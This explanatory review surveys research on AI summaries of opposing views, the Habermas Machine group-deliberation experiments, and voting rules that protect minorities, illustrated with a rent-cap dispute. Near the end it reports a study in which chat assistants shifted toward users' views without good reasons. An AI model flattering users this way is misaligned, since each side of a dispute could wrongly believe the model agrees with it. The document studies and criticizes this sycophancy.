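GPT-4o beat the human editors on every scale. Its biggest lead was on the scale for reasons, as expected, since the editors' sentences were half as long and left little room for them. The ratings for left and right summaries were similar, but five of the six students who gave them called themselves liberal to some degree and the sixth a moderate, so no conservative checked the summaries of the right. A liberal student can judge whether a summary matches the passages, but a conservative might still not accept it as accurate.

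Better models were also better at telling the sides apart. Mistral 7B copied about as much from the opposing side's passages as from those of the side it was supposed to summarize, while GPT-4o copied clearly more from the correct side. When Deas and McKeown gave the models only one side's passages, Mistral's summaries of the left rose from 30 to 52 out of 100 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary. GPT-4o's rose only from 41 to 44. Sorting letters by side before summarizing them would therefore help a council with a weak model much more than one with a strong model.

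Deas and McKeown conclude that all the models struggle to be faithful to the intended side. They base this on automatic scores, which are less trustworthy than the students' ratings. AlignScore gave one summary 0.8 and another 94.4, although the researchers found no noticeable errors in either. Their automatic scores for target, attitude and strength barely correlated with the students' ratings of individual summaries.

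### Picking the best of nine drafts

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, therefore tested the scores before using them. Annotators marked the key points in 50 PoliSum articles, and the researchers built 370 summaries that contained known numbers of correct and incorrect points. For each summary,

coverage = correct key points in the summary / all key points on that side

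faithfulness = correct key points in the summary / all key points in the summary.

Suppose the left makes four key points, and a summary of the left includes two of them plus one that belongs to the right. Coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, and faithfulness is 2/3, or 0.67. A language model judge with a detailed scoring guide tracked true coverage well, with a correlation of 0.71. AlignScore had a correlation of 0.65 with true faithfulness, so it is useful on average despite its failures on single summaries. SummaC, the other faithfulness measure in the PoliSum study, had no correlation with the true values.

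The researchers then compared ways of writing the summaries, all with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In reranking, the model writes nine drafts, a second model scores each one for coverage and faithfulness, and the program keeps the best. A further version uses the scored drafts to train the model to favor the better ones. Annotators checked the summaries against the articles.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Key points included | Key points left out | Unsupported points |
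|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Best of nine drafts | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Training on scored drafts | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Both methods helped more than asking the model to revise its own draft or having several copies of it debate. The best summaries still left out an average of 2.5 of the roughly 4.2 key points on their side. Summaries this short have to leave something out, but their length doesn't justify the average of 0.6 points each that the annotators couldn't find in the articles.

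High coverage has a drawback that the scores don't measure. The annotators' rules allow at most one key point per passage, so a summary with perfect coverage again aggregates views point by point, this time within one side, and presents points from four or five different writers as what "the left" believes.

One of the paper's examples summarizes left-leaning commentary on President Biden after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. One writer argues that Biden must step forward and give voters reasons to believe in Democrats, while another argues that the immediate goal is to "dump Biden". According to the trained model's summary, the left sees his slow response as damaging to his image and to Democrats' chances. Ri and colleagues present the summary as a success because it captures three key points where a single draft captured one. However, it omits the writers'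 disagreement over whether to rescue Biden or replace him.

Writing "the left" and "the right" instead of "Americans" avoids implying that the two sides agree, but it can still imply that everyone on one side agrees. The students' ratings for agreement within a side were meant to catch this problem, and sometimes a single word can prevent it. In Deas and McKeown's example, "The right generally praises McConnell", about the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, the word "generally" allows for conservatives who don't.

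### A separate hearing for each document

Instead of writing two summaries, a system can collect the arguments on both sides in an outline and write one text from it. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, modeled such a system on a panel discussion. The name stands for a mixture of document speakers. For a question such as "Is law school worth it?", it works as follows:

1. A search program finds the three passages in each document that are most relevant to the question. A language model reads them and plans a few topics, such as costs and jobs.
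2. For each topic, the model acts as moderator. It picks the documents that have something to contribute and writes a separate question for each. On jobs, it might ask one document about market trends and another about where graduates of elite universities find work.
3. The model answers each question from passages of that one document, without seeing the others. It lists facts that support "yes" and facts that support "no".
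4. The program files these facts in an outline under their topic, with the source and the yes or no label.
5. The model writes a three-sentence paragraph on each topic from the outline and cites its sources.

Models often underuse documents that are in the middle of a long prompt or that contradict the training data. Processing each document separately is meant to prevent both problems.

Balepur and colleagues tested MoDS on 290 controversial questions from web searches and 183 from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates, with about ten documents for each question. All the methods used the same version of GPT-4 and wrote summaries of about the same length. The researchers measured how many documents each summary cited and how far those documents were from an even split between yes and no. These are the results for Debatepedia with three topics per summary. On the second measure, zero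 is a perfectly even split.

| Method | Documents cited in the summary | Documents cited per paragraph | Distance from an even split, summary | Distance from an even split, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Summarize each document, then combine | 79% | 36% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| MoDS | 87% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

MoDS made its largest gains within paragraphs. Averaged over all the tests, its paragraphs scored 38 percent better than the next-best method's on documents cited, 48 percent better on closeness to an even split, and 59 percent better on matching the documents' own split between yes and no. Over a whole summary, the simpler method of summarizing each document and combining the results came close to MoDS, and on the web questions it was just as balanced. Balance within paragraphs still matters, because a summary could look even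 overall while citing only critics on costs and only enthusiasts on jobs.

Seventy-six people also rated summaries of 20 questions from each collection on a scale of 1 to 5. On Debatepedia, they rated MoDS's paragraphs 3.84 for balance, compared with 2.78 for a single prompt and 3.10 for combined summaries. On the web questions, MoDS scored only slightly higher than combined summaries (3.93 against 3.85). They found the summaries from all the methods about equally easy to read, even though MoDS included more sources.

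Balepur and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. When the model handled all the documents together instead of one at a time, the share of web documents in each section of the outline fell from 79 to 47 percent. Replacing the outline with running text also made the final summaries less complete and less balanced. The moderator's choice of documents was less useful. When the program consulted every document on every topic, the summaries of web questions cited 96 percent of the documents instead of 90 percent and were at least as balanced. Choosing documents mainly saves money, so a council that wants every letter considered could skip that step.

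### Merging film reviews before writing

In MoDS, the outline still contains both sides when the model starts to write. The pipeline that Aghaebe and colleagues tested in January 2026 goes further and settles on a combined position first. Its material is film reviews, and the aim is a short text like the "critics' consensus" that the review site Rotten Tomatoes publishes for each film. The pipeline has four steps:

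1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A score of 1 is positive and 0 is negative, with values in between allowed. If the critic doesn't mention an aspect, it stays blank.
2. The program considers every possible verdict on the film, meaning every way of calling each aspect good or bad. With seven aspects there are 2⁷, or 128. For each one, it calculates how far the verdict is from each critic's scores and adds up the distances.
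3. It picks the verdict with the smallest total distance. If several tie, it takes their average.
4. A language model turns the verdict on each aspect into a short sentence, and then turns the sentences into a paragraph.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of belief merging, used here so that the language model doesn't decide what the critics think and only has to put it into words. The researchers compared this approach with Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and combines them as it writes. The test used 914 films with an average of 94 very short reviews each, and GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 to 10. The two most relevant scores here are coverage, which measures how many of the important opinions appear, and contrast, which measures how clearly the text expresses disagreements between critics.

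| Model | Coverage, combined while writing | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, combined while writing | Contrast, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Merging made all five models perform about equally well on coverage. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently large models can match that coverage without merging. The table only partly supports this, since Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model also matched it, while a Llama model twice that size did not. Part of Llama's problem was more basic than handling disagreement. Given the full set of reviews for the film *The Words*, both Llama models responded with pieces of computer code. After merging, they had the much easier job of joining seven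 short statements.

The contrast scores are hard to believe. In the instructions that the paper reprints, the writing model gets a 1 or a 0 for each aspect and nothing about how many critics disagreed, so acting that 48 of 94 critics liked looks the same as acting that everybody liked. The merged summaries of *The Words* accordingly praise the acting and visuals and criticize the plot, without mentioning any disagreement among critics. GPT-5's summary of the full reviews at least says that some aspects "receive some praise". The judge may have given credit for contrasts between aspects ("strong performances, weak script") when it was supposed to look for contrasts between critics. The researchers also read summaries of 50 films themselves and found that merging reduced the suppression of minority views, especially for Llama, but it is unclear how views that never reach the writing model could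 survive.

### Why the merged verdict can belong to no critic

Aghaebe and colleagues write that their method finds a compromise "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting". But by the formula in the paper's appendix, the method as they used it is majority voting on each aspect whenever critics' scores are 0 or 1.

Write w for a verdict, which has a 1 or a 0 for each aspect, and s(c, a) for critic c's score on aspect a. If the verdict calls the aspect good, the distance on that aspect is 1 − s(c, a). If it calls the aspect bad, the distance is s(c, a). The total is

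D(w) = Σ over critics Σ over aspects distance(w, c, a).

The program would get the same total if it added up the critics' distances on the script, then on the acting, and so on. Each sum depends only on the verdict for that aspect. The appendix includes no rule linking the aspects, so making each sum as small as possible separately gives the smallest total.

Suppose n critics mention the script, and their average score is m. Calling the script good carries a penalty of n(1 − m), and calling it bad carries a penalty of nm, so "good" has the lower penalty whenever m is above one half. If all the scores are 0 or 1, m is the share of critics who liked the script, and the majority view has the lower penalty. If exactly half liked it, both answers tie, and averaging gives 0.5.

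With scores in between, the result can differ from a majority vote because strong feelings count for more. If two critics give the script 0.4 and a third gives it 1, the average is 0.6 and the verdict is "good", although two of the three lean the other way. The program still decides each aspect by itself.

A combined verdict can be one that nobody holds, for the same reason that the winning combination of candidates can be one that nobody voted for in the paradox of multiple elections. Suppose three critics agree that a film succeeds if its script, acting and pacing are all good, and fails otherwise.

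| | Script | Acting | Pacing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | good | good | bad | fails |
| Critic 2 | good | bad | good | fails |
| Critic 3 | bad | good | good | fails |

With four aspects there are 16 possible verdicts. These are the distances for four of them.

| Verdict (script, acting, pacing, overall) | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, good, good, fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
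| good, good, bad, fails | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| good, good, good, succeeds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| bad, bad, bad, fails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The first has the smallest total of all 16. A language model could easily turn it into "Despite a sharp script, fine acting and brisk pacing, the film never quite works." None of the critics thinks this, though it sounds like a typical review, and it breaks their own rule, as the employees' majority votes on the pay rise did. People can inspect and repeat an explicit aggregation, which is an advantage over leaving it to a language model, but the program can still pick a position that nobody holds.

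Belief merging can require every verdict to obey set rules, a remedy that the film study did not use. If the program had to follow the critics' rule about success, only eight verdicts would remain, and the three critics' own verdicts would tie for the smallest total, at 4. But the pipeline averages tied verdicts, so it would report two thirds each for script, acting and pacing, and zero overall. Rounding those scores would again give the verdict that nobody holds.

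The problem is more likely when critics leave some aspects blank. The reviews averaged 21 words, so few critics can have covered all seven aspects. The majority on pacing may come from a different set of critics than the majority on plot, as can happen when residents write only about what bothers them.

### False balance

Splitting a summary into two sides suggests that they have comparable support. If 95 residents supported a rent cap and five opposed it, giving each side a paragraph would represent the five well but make the council think the town was evenly divided. Balepur and colleagues' main measure of balance would score such a summary highly, because it treats an even split as ideal whatever the sources contain. This preference for even splits made little difference in their tests, since on average 62 to 65 percent of the documents supported the majority side.

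The other studies also chose material in which equal treatment was roughly right. Kim and Zhai discarded sets of reviews in which one side dominated heavily. The healthcare survey had 45 percent for the bill and 48 percent against. PoliSum leaves out issues on which The Flip Side wrote no separate summaries, mostly because the two parties largely agreed. These choices make sense for testing whether a program can describe a disagreement, but the studies don't show how the methods behave when a disagreement is lopsided or barely exists.

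Kim and Zhai also built a set of 100 sentences about the safety of the artificial sweetener aspartame, taking 50 from a web search for "aspartame is safe" and 50 from a search for "aspartame is dangerous". The set would look much the same whether scientists were evenly divided or nearly unanimous, as long as enough people had written on each side. A summary of it could show readers what the two camps say, but giving them equal space would not show which camp is right.

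Balepur and colleagues limit their method to questions on which both answers are equally valid, and give "Is the earth flat?" as an example of a question they would exclude. But someone has to decide whether both answers are equally valid before the program starts, and that is often what people are arguing about.

Even on a suitable question, the format can put a weak argument next to a strong one. Under one topic, a MoDS outline on whether electric cars are beneficial lists as "yes" points both that they reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 17 to 22 percent and that Mercedes-Benz is committed to electrification. The second is hardly evidence of a benefit, but a count of sources gives the two equal weight.

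Two-sided summaries also tend to leave out how many people on each side gave each reason. The polling company Gallup, which ran the healthcare survey, grouped people's reasons by hand, and Paul and colleagues list the most common ones.

| Reason for supporting the bill | Share of supporters | Reason for opposing the bill | Share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people lack insurance | 29% | It will raise the cost of insurance | 20% |
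| The system is broken | 18% | It does not address the real problems | 19% |
| It would help control costs | 12% | More information is needed | 8% |
| There is a moral duty to provide care | 12% | Too much government involvement | 8% |

A sentence such as "Opponents fear higher insurance costs" would describe a fifth of them. Those who wanted more information might have changed their minds after reading a good explanation, but those who objected to government involvement probably wouldn't have. Paul and colleagues gave more credit to summaries that captured the common reasons, but the sentences their program selected don't show how common each reason was. Gallup's table shows this in a few words per reason, and a language model could write something similar if given the counts.

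At the extreme, a system could supply an opposing side that the sources lack. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a tool that turns a Reddit discussion into an "agree" summary, a "disagree" summary and a merged one that represents both equally. A language model writes the opinions for each side, optionally using material from other documents, so the tool could produce a full set of objections even if nearly everyone in the discussion agreed. The researchers measured how much the opinions differed from each other, which doesn't show whether anyone in the discussion held them.

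Ghosh and colleagues evaluated the summaries themselves only lightly. They had a language model judge them and reported scores from the writing assistant Grammarly, which rated the merged summaries slightly less fluent than the separate ones (86 out of 100, compared with 90 and 94). They explain that no established benchmark exists for summaries meant to preserve several positions.

Equal treatment is easier to defend for what people want than for what they predict. The council has no reason to rank a tenant's wish for security above or below a landlord's wish for a decent return. But whether a 3 percent cap would leave enough money for repairs is partly a factual question, which other towns' experience might help answer. A report can describe both predictions in the same neutral tone, include how many people made each, and add what is known about repairs in towns with a cap. Without that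 evidence, landlords and tenants may both find their views described correctly, but the council still can't tell whose prediction is more likely to come true.

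## Experiments in which groups vote on a joint statement

A council that has to act may want a joint statement that tenants and landlords would both sign, as well as a fair account of both sides. The natural test is to show the statement to the people whose opinions went into it and ask whether they agree. Researchers at Google DeepMind have done this with several thousand people in Britain, in groups of about five.

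### A model that predicts who will agree

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter language model. People in groups of four or five each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted statements for the group, and every member rated each draft from 1 to 7 on its quality and, separately, on how much they agreed with it.

The drafting model was trained on statements that people had rated as high in quality, and a second model, called the reward model, was trained on the agreement scores. The reward model predicts how much a person will agree with a draft, given the question and that person's opinion. To write a new statement, the system produces 16 drafts, predicts every member's score for each, and picks the draft that has the best predicted scores for the group as a whole.

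What counts as best for the group depends on how much the least satisfied member matters. Bakker and colleagues used a formula from welfare economics,

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where n is the number of members and uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i. With α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. Suppose five people would give one draft scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all give another a 5. The average favors the first draft, by 6 to 5, although one person rejects it. The lowest score favors the second, by 5 to 2.

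When the researchers tried three settings with real groups, the choice of setting made no reliable difference. Neither the average rating nor the lowest one changed as the theory predicted. The researchers suspect that choosing by the average had already raised dissenters' ratings, which left little for the other settings to improve.

Groups preferred the trained system's statements to those of the same language model without the training more than 70 percent of the time. Agreement improved much less. On about half the questions, at least one member started out on the opposite side from the rest. On those questions, everyone at least somewhat agreed with the trained system's statement only 41 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the untrained model's.

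In one of the paper's examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three were against a ban, and the fourth wanted one because smoking puts pressure on the health service. The system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, which it called a private space. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of the ban somewhat disagreed.

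Another version of the model proposed a ban only in homes with children. All four members, including the one who wanted a full ban, rated this lower than the majority's position, even though two of the opponents had written that children should not be near smoke. A midpoint between opposing views can be a poor compromise as well as a poor description of them, as a 6 percent rent cap might be.

The system could also win approval without combining members' views. Its statement on whether the government should subsidize house prices begins with "We believe" and then repeats one member's paragraph almost word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". The statement leaves out another member's opposition to any subsidy. Predicting approval doesn't prevent such copying, because one person's paragraph is a strong candidate if most members would accept it.

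### Leaving people out without telling them

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements drew on the group's opinions or were agreeable to anybody. For some drafts, they secretly gave the model only three or four of a group's five opinions. All five members then rated these drafts.

Members whose opinions the model never saw agreed less with the joint statement, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. People can find a text well written even when it leaves out their views, so a council that asks residents only whether a summary is clear and well argued could easily miss the omission.

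Half a point is a modest loss, though. In a group of five, the person left out often agrees with someone whose opinion the model did see, and some statements would appeal to most people anyway. The experiment is more like losing one of sixty tenants' letters than losing all forty letters from landlords.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, from 2024, keeps the drafting model and the reward model but adds real votes and a round of criticism. As *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes it, a discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

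1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The drafting model writes 16 candidate statements from these opinions.
3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 so that members have several statements to choose from.
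5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to each other. Mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator hears each party in private and then makes a proposal to all of them.

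Rankings avoid a problem with adding up scores. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay by several of the system's designers, explains that adding scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and rewards people who exaggerate. The Schulze method instead compares statements two at a time, by how many people rank one above the other. It also stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. But if three of five members share a favorite, that statement wins however the other two rank it, which puts minorities at a disadvantage.

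The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to raise people's endorsement of the statements, according to the essay. It also introduces a risk that ordinary elections don't have, because the reward model casts each person's vote. The essay warns that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. If it misread a landlord's letter, he could still rank the final statements himself, but the simulated election might already have eliminated the draft he would have liked.

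### Preferred to a human's statement

The research involved 5,734 people. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine. There was no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time.

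This doesn't show how many people agreed with either statement. A tenant and a landlord could both dislike two drafts and still rank the same one higher. The members also answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?", and the machine's statements did better there too, with an odds ratio of 1.36. If half of the responses to human statements had reached a given level of agreement, about 58 percent of the responses to the machine's would have. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but their advantage in agreement remained after the researchers allowed for length.

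Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine was apparently better at writing something people would support, but no better at describing what the group thought.

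A survey in the main experiments comes closer to measuring how well the text fitted people. These experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups and 1,047 rounds, each on one question. At the end of a round, members chose the text that best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement 67 percent of the time, which is impressive for one text shared by about five people. The other 33 percent of the time, they still chose their own original opinion, even after two votes and a set of critiques. Those who chose the group statement may have found it only the better of the two.

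Members preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques over the first winner in 64 to 68 percent of cases. To test whether people simply liked the later text because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received the critiques. Members still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

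### How far the groups moved

The researchers also asked members where they stood on the issue itself before and after the discussions. They measured group agreement as the difference between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. For five people who all take a side,

| Split | Group agreement |
|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 20 points |
| 4 against 1 | 60 points |
| 5 against 0 | 100 points |

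Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group split three to two joins the majority, agreement rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch every five rounds. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on the issue rose from 23 percent to 39 percent by the end.

People's own accounts are consistent with this. In 30 percent of responses they said they had moved closer to the group, and in 60 percent they reported no change. A group could endorse its statement while still divided on the issue, so neither figure measures approval of the text.

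In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement within their groups didn't rise. In rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, groups converged by a similar amount, so having one shared text to respond to may matter more than whether a person or an AI writes it.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups' opinions tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

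A shift like this could mean that people found the same arguments convincing, or that the machine was steering them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no reliable link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test measured only how far each text leaned for or against, and a text can also persuade through the facts and reasons it includes.

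### How much weight the minority got

To see whose views shaped the statements, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. They drew a line from a plain "no" on each question to a plain "yes" and measured where each text fell along it. Then they estimated the weight w in

statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions.

Minority members made up 29 percent of the groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was 0.29, in proportion to their numbers, and it rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The researchers conclude that the machine avoids a tyranny of the majority. People still moved towards the majority position more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

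The critiques moved the statement toward the minority by only 7 percent of the distance between the two sides. Suppose "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, and the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's 0.2. Raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 then moves the statement from about 0.63 to about 0.58.

A text's position on a line also can't show why it falls there. "Tenants want the cap and landlords oppose it" would probably fall near the middle, and so would "Residents want a 6 percent cap", but only the first gives the landlords' view. The weight shows that dissent influenced the statements, but not that dissenters could find their own opinions in them.

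*habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, goes through a discussion of compulsory voting from the paper's supplement. The winning statement acknowledges some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposes it, and suggests that the government encourage turnout without coercion. No member had proposed this, but a joint statement can include new ideas, unlike a report. Four of the five members ended up against fining people who don't vote. The fifth, who had dropped out before the critiques, still disagreed.

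Larger groups could make it easier to lose the minority's view. In their essay, the designers suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, having each table write a statement of its common ground, and then combining the statements in further rounds. They like that people could inspect the statements at every level. But suppose the hundred residents in the rent dispute sat at ten tables, each with six tenants and four landlords. If every table's statement leaned towards the cap, the next round would receive ten statements for it and none against, even though landlords made up 40 percent of every table.

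### Compromises between two views of a place

In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish compromise from consensus using the example of a household whose members want chicken, beef and lamb for dinner. They have a consensus that they want meat, but that doesn't settle which meat to eat, just as a shared wish for fair and affordable housing doesn't settle how to provide it. They reach a compromise if they eat chicken tonight and leave the beef and lamb for another time.

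The study used 2,400 pairs of opinions about public places. In each pair, one person felt safe or welcome and the other felt less safe or excluded, and both suggested improvements. The language model Claude 3 Opus wrote compromises in four ways:

- from a single prompt;
- step by step, by listing each person's suggestions and looking for similarities before writing;
- step by step, with the model scoring and revising its own work;
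- step by step, with scores from a separate model that estimated how close the compromise was to each view in emotional content.

The researchers call a compromise "empathically neutral" if it is equally close to both views, meaning |score A − score B| is near zero. They had 50 people judge compromises from three of the four methods, leaving out the one in which the model scored itself. Each rater took the side of either the positive or the negative person and scored five options for each of five pairs. One option was the other side's view.

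| Option | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's view | 0% | 1% |
| Single prompt | 5% | 13% |
| Step by step | 18% | 24% |
| Step by step with outside scores, one compromise | 37% | 33% |
| Step by step with outside scores, another compromise | 40% | 29% |

The method with outside scores had two chances to win because it had two entries, but each entry alone did about twice as well as the plain step-by-step version. The feedback therefore seems to help. The table doesn't show whether a compromise would settle a real dispute, because the raters were role-playing, and a real landlord may be harder to satisfy than someone pretending to be one. The figures also combine raters from both sides, so they don't show how often two opponents would have accepted the same proposal.

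Equal distance is also an odd standard for choosing a compromise. By that standard, a statement that scores 0.3 with both sides is better than one that scores 0.9 with one side and 0.8 with the other, though both sides would presumably prefer the second.

The paper's example raises a similar doubt. One person feels safe in a close-knit neighborhood and would like more streetlights. Another feels unsafe in a local park in the evening and wants security, cameras and a ban on drug users. The paper presents volunteer-led evening activities in the park as a balanced compromise, and motion-activated lights with discreet cameras as an unbalanced one that ignores the first person's values. Yet the lights and cameras give each person something close to what they asked for, while neither had mentioned volunteers. The volunteers may still be the better idea, but someone would have to ask the two people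 to find out.

### Whether groups should aim for agreement

In the DeepMind experiments, more agreement counts as a success, and several critics think this misunderstands deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a machine built to generate consensus produces, and how inclusive that agreement is. According to Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not argue that deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus.

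In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design narrows politics and gives people a secondary role. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the designers built a system to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as proof that deliberation had worked.

In the rent dispute, if the council asks for a joint statement, the easiest way to get one may be to leave out repairs, where the two sides make opposite predictions. The statement could be popular and sincere, but the council would never learn that it needs evidence on repair costs. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions the group hadn't supported.

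Some of the criticism is too strong for the evidence. Most participants reported no change of view, and many groups stayed divided. In surveys after the discussions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These results suggest that agreement wasn't forced, but people can feel comfortable with a process that has the wrong aim, so the surveys don't settle the objection.

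Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue more generally that AI systems should make disagreement visible. They worry that chat assistants that learn from human approval come to agree with whoever is talking to them. A tenant and a landlord could each ask about the cap and come away believing the assistant was on their side. The researchers want assistants to admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for good reasons, not because the user insists. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for doing so.

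This applies to joint statements only by analogy. The Habermas Machine also learns from approval, but its statements need the approval of people who disagree with each other, so a statement that flattered the tenants would lose the landlords' votes. This keeps it from simply repeating one user's opinion, but its statements can still be vague, since a draft that avoids the dispute offends nobody.

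The designers answer much of this well in their essay, although they first presented it in April 2025 and did not write it as a reply to Vishwarupe and colleagues. They borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. On this view, a joint statement can include a report of opinions, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". It can set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation, and the landlords can sign it without giving anything up.

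The answer works for the idea of common ground better than for the system as built. Nothing in the machine's selection rule specifically rewards a draft for naming a disagreement. Such a draft wins only if the reward model expects people to rank it above one that says "we believe". Zaghouani proposes to change the rule. Every statement would need a line that names unresolved conflicts, and the system would choose the statement with the highest value of

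α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure,

where diversity measures how well the statement reflects minority views, erasure measures how much important criticism it omits, and the participants help to set the weights. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. To trace where a clause came from, the system would remove an opinion and write the clause again, much as Bakker and colleagues left out opinions to see who would object. Zaghouani presents this as a plan for future tests, so it is unknown whether people would still endorse the statements.

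The experiments so far also leave it unclear what people meant when they endorsed a statement. The designers acknowledge that some may have done so because it reflected a fair process or a "settled disagreement", not because it matched their views. A landlord who endorses "We agree that repairs matter, but we disagree about the cap" may only be accepting it as accurate, while one who endorses "We support a cap" has changed his mind. Both count equally as endorsement, and separating them would require also asking each participant whether the statement describes his own position correctly.

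## Selection rules that guarantee minorities a say in a joint statement

The Habermas Machine chooses its joint statements with the Schulze method, which counts how many people rank one statement above another. In DeepMind's experiments, minority opinions influenced the first winning statements roughly in proportion to the minority's size, but that was an average over many groups. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every group, including one whose majority would ignore everyone else.

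### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. In the rent dispute, the insult might call landlords parasites. All hundred residents rank the neutral drafts equally. The sixty tenants, still angry about last year's rent increase, slightly prefer the insult to any neutral draft, while the forty landlords detest it. Under the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, the insult beats each neutral draft by 60 to 40 and becomes the residents' joint statement.

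The 99 neutral drafts don't help the landlords because the Schulze method is clone-proof, meaning that adding more statements that voters treat as equivalent doesn't change the result. This keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but here it makes the 99 neutral drafts count as one. The method also uses only rankings, so the result doesn't reflect that the tenants' preference is slight and the landlords' is strong.

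A decent drafting model will rarely insult anyone, but one-sided drafts are much more common, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different standard in 1981, under which a group's power to block a statement grows with its size. A group with 30 percent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70 percent of the possible statements. In general, a coalition T of the n members blocks a statement if

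|T|/n + μ(S) > 1,

where S is the set of statements that everyone in T prefers to it, and μ(S) is that set's share of all possible statements. The proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

The landlords can block the insult, since 0.40 + 0.99 = 1.39, which is more than 1. Even two landlords could block it, since 0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01. The tenants can't block the neutral drafts, because they prefer only one draft to the neutral ones, and 0.60 + 0.01 is far below 1.

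A smaller example shows how the rule treats ordinary disagreement. Maya and Noah are tenants, Olga is a landlord, and they have four possible statements.

| | Maya | Noah | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Strict cap | Strict cap | No cap |
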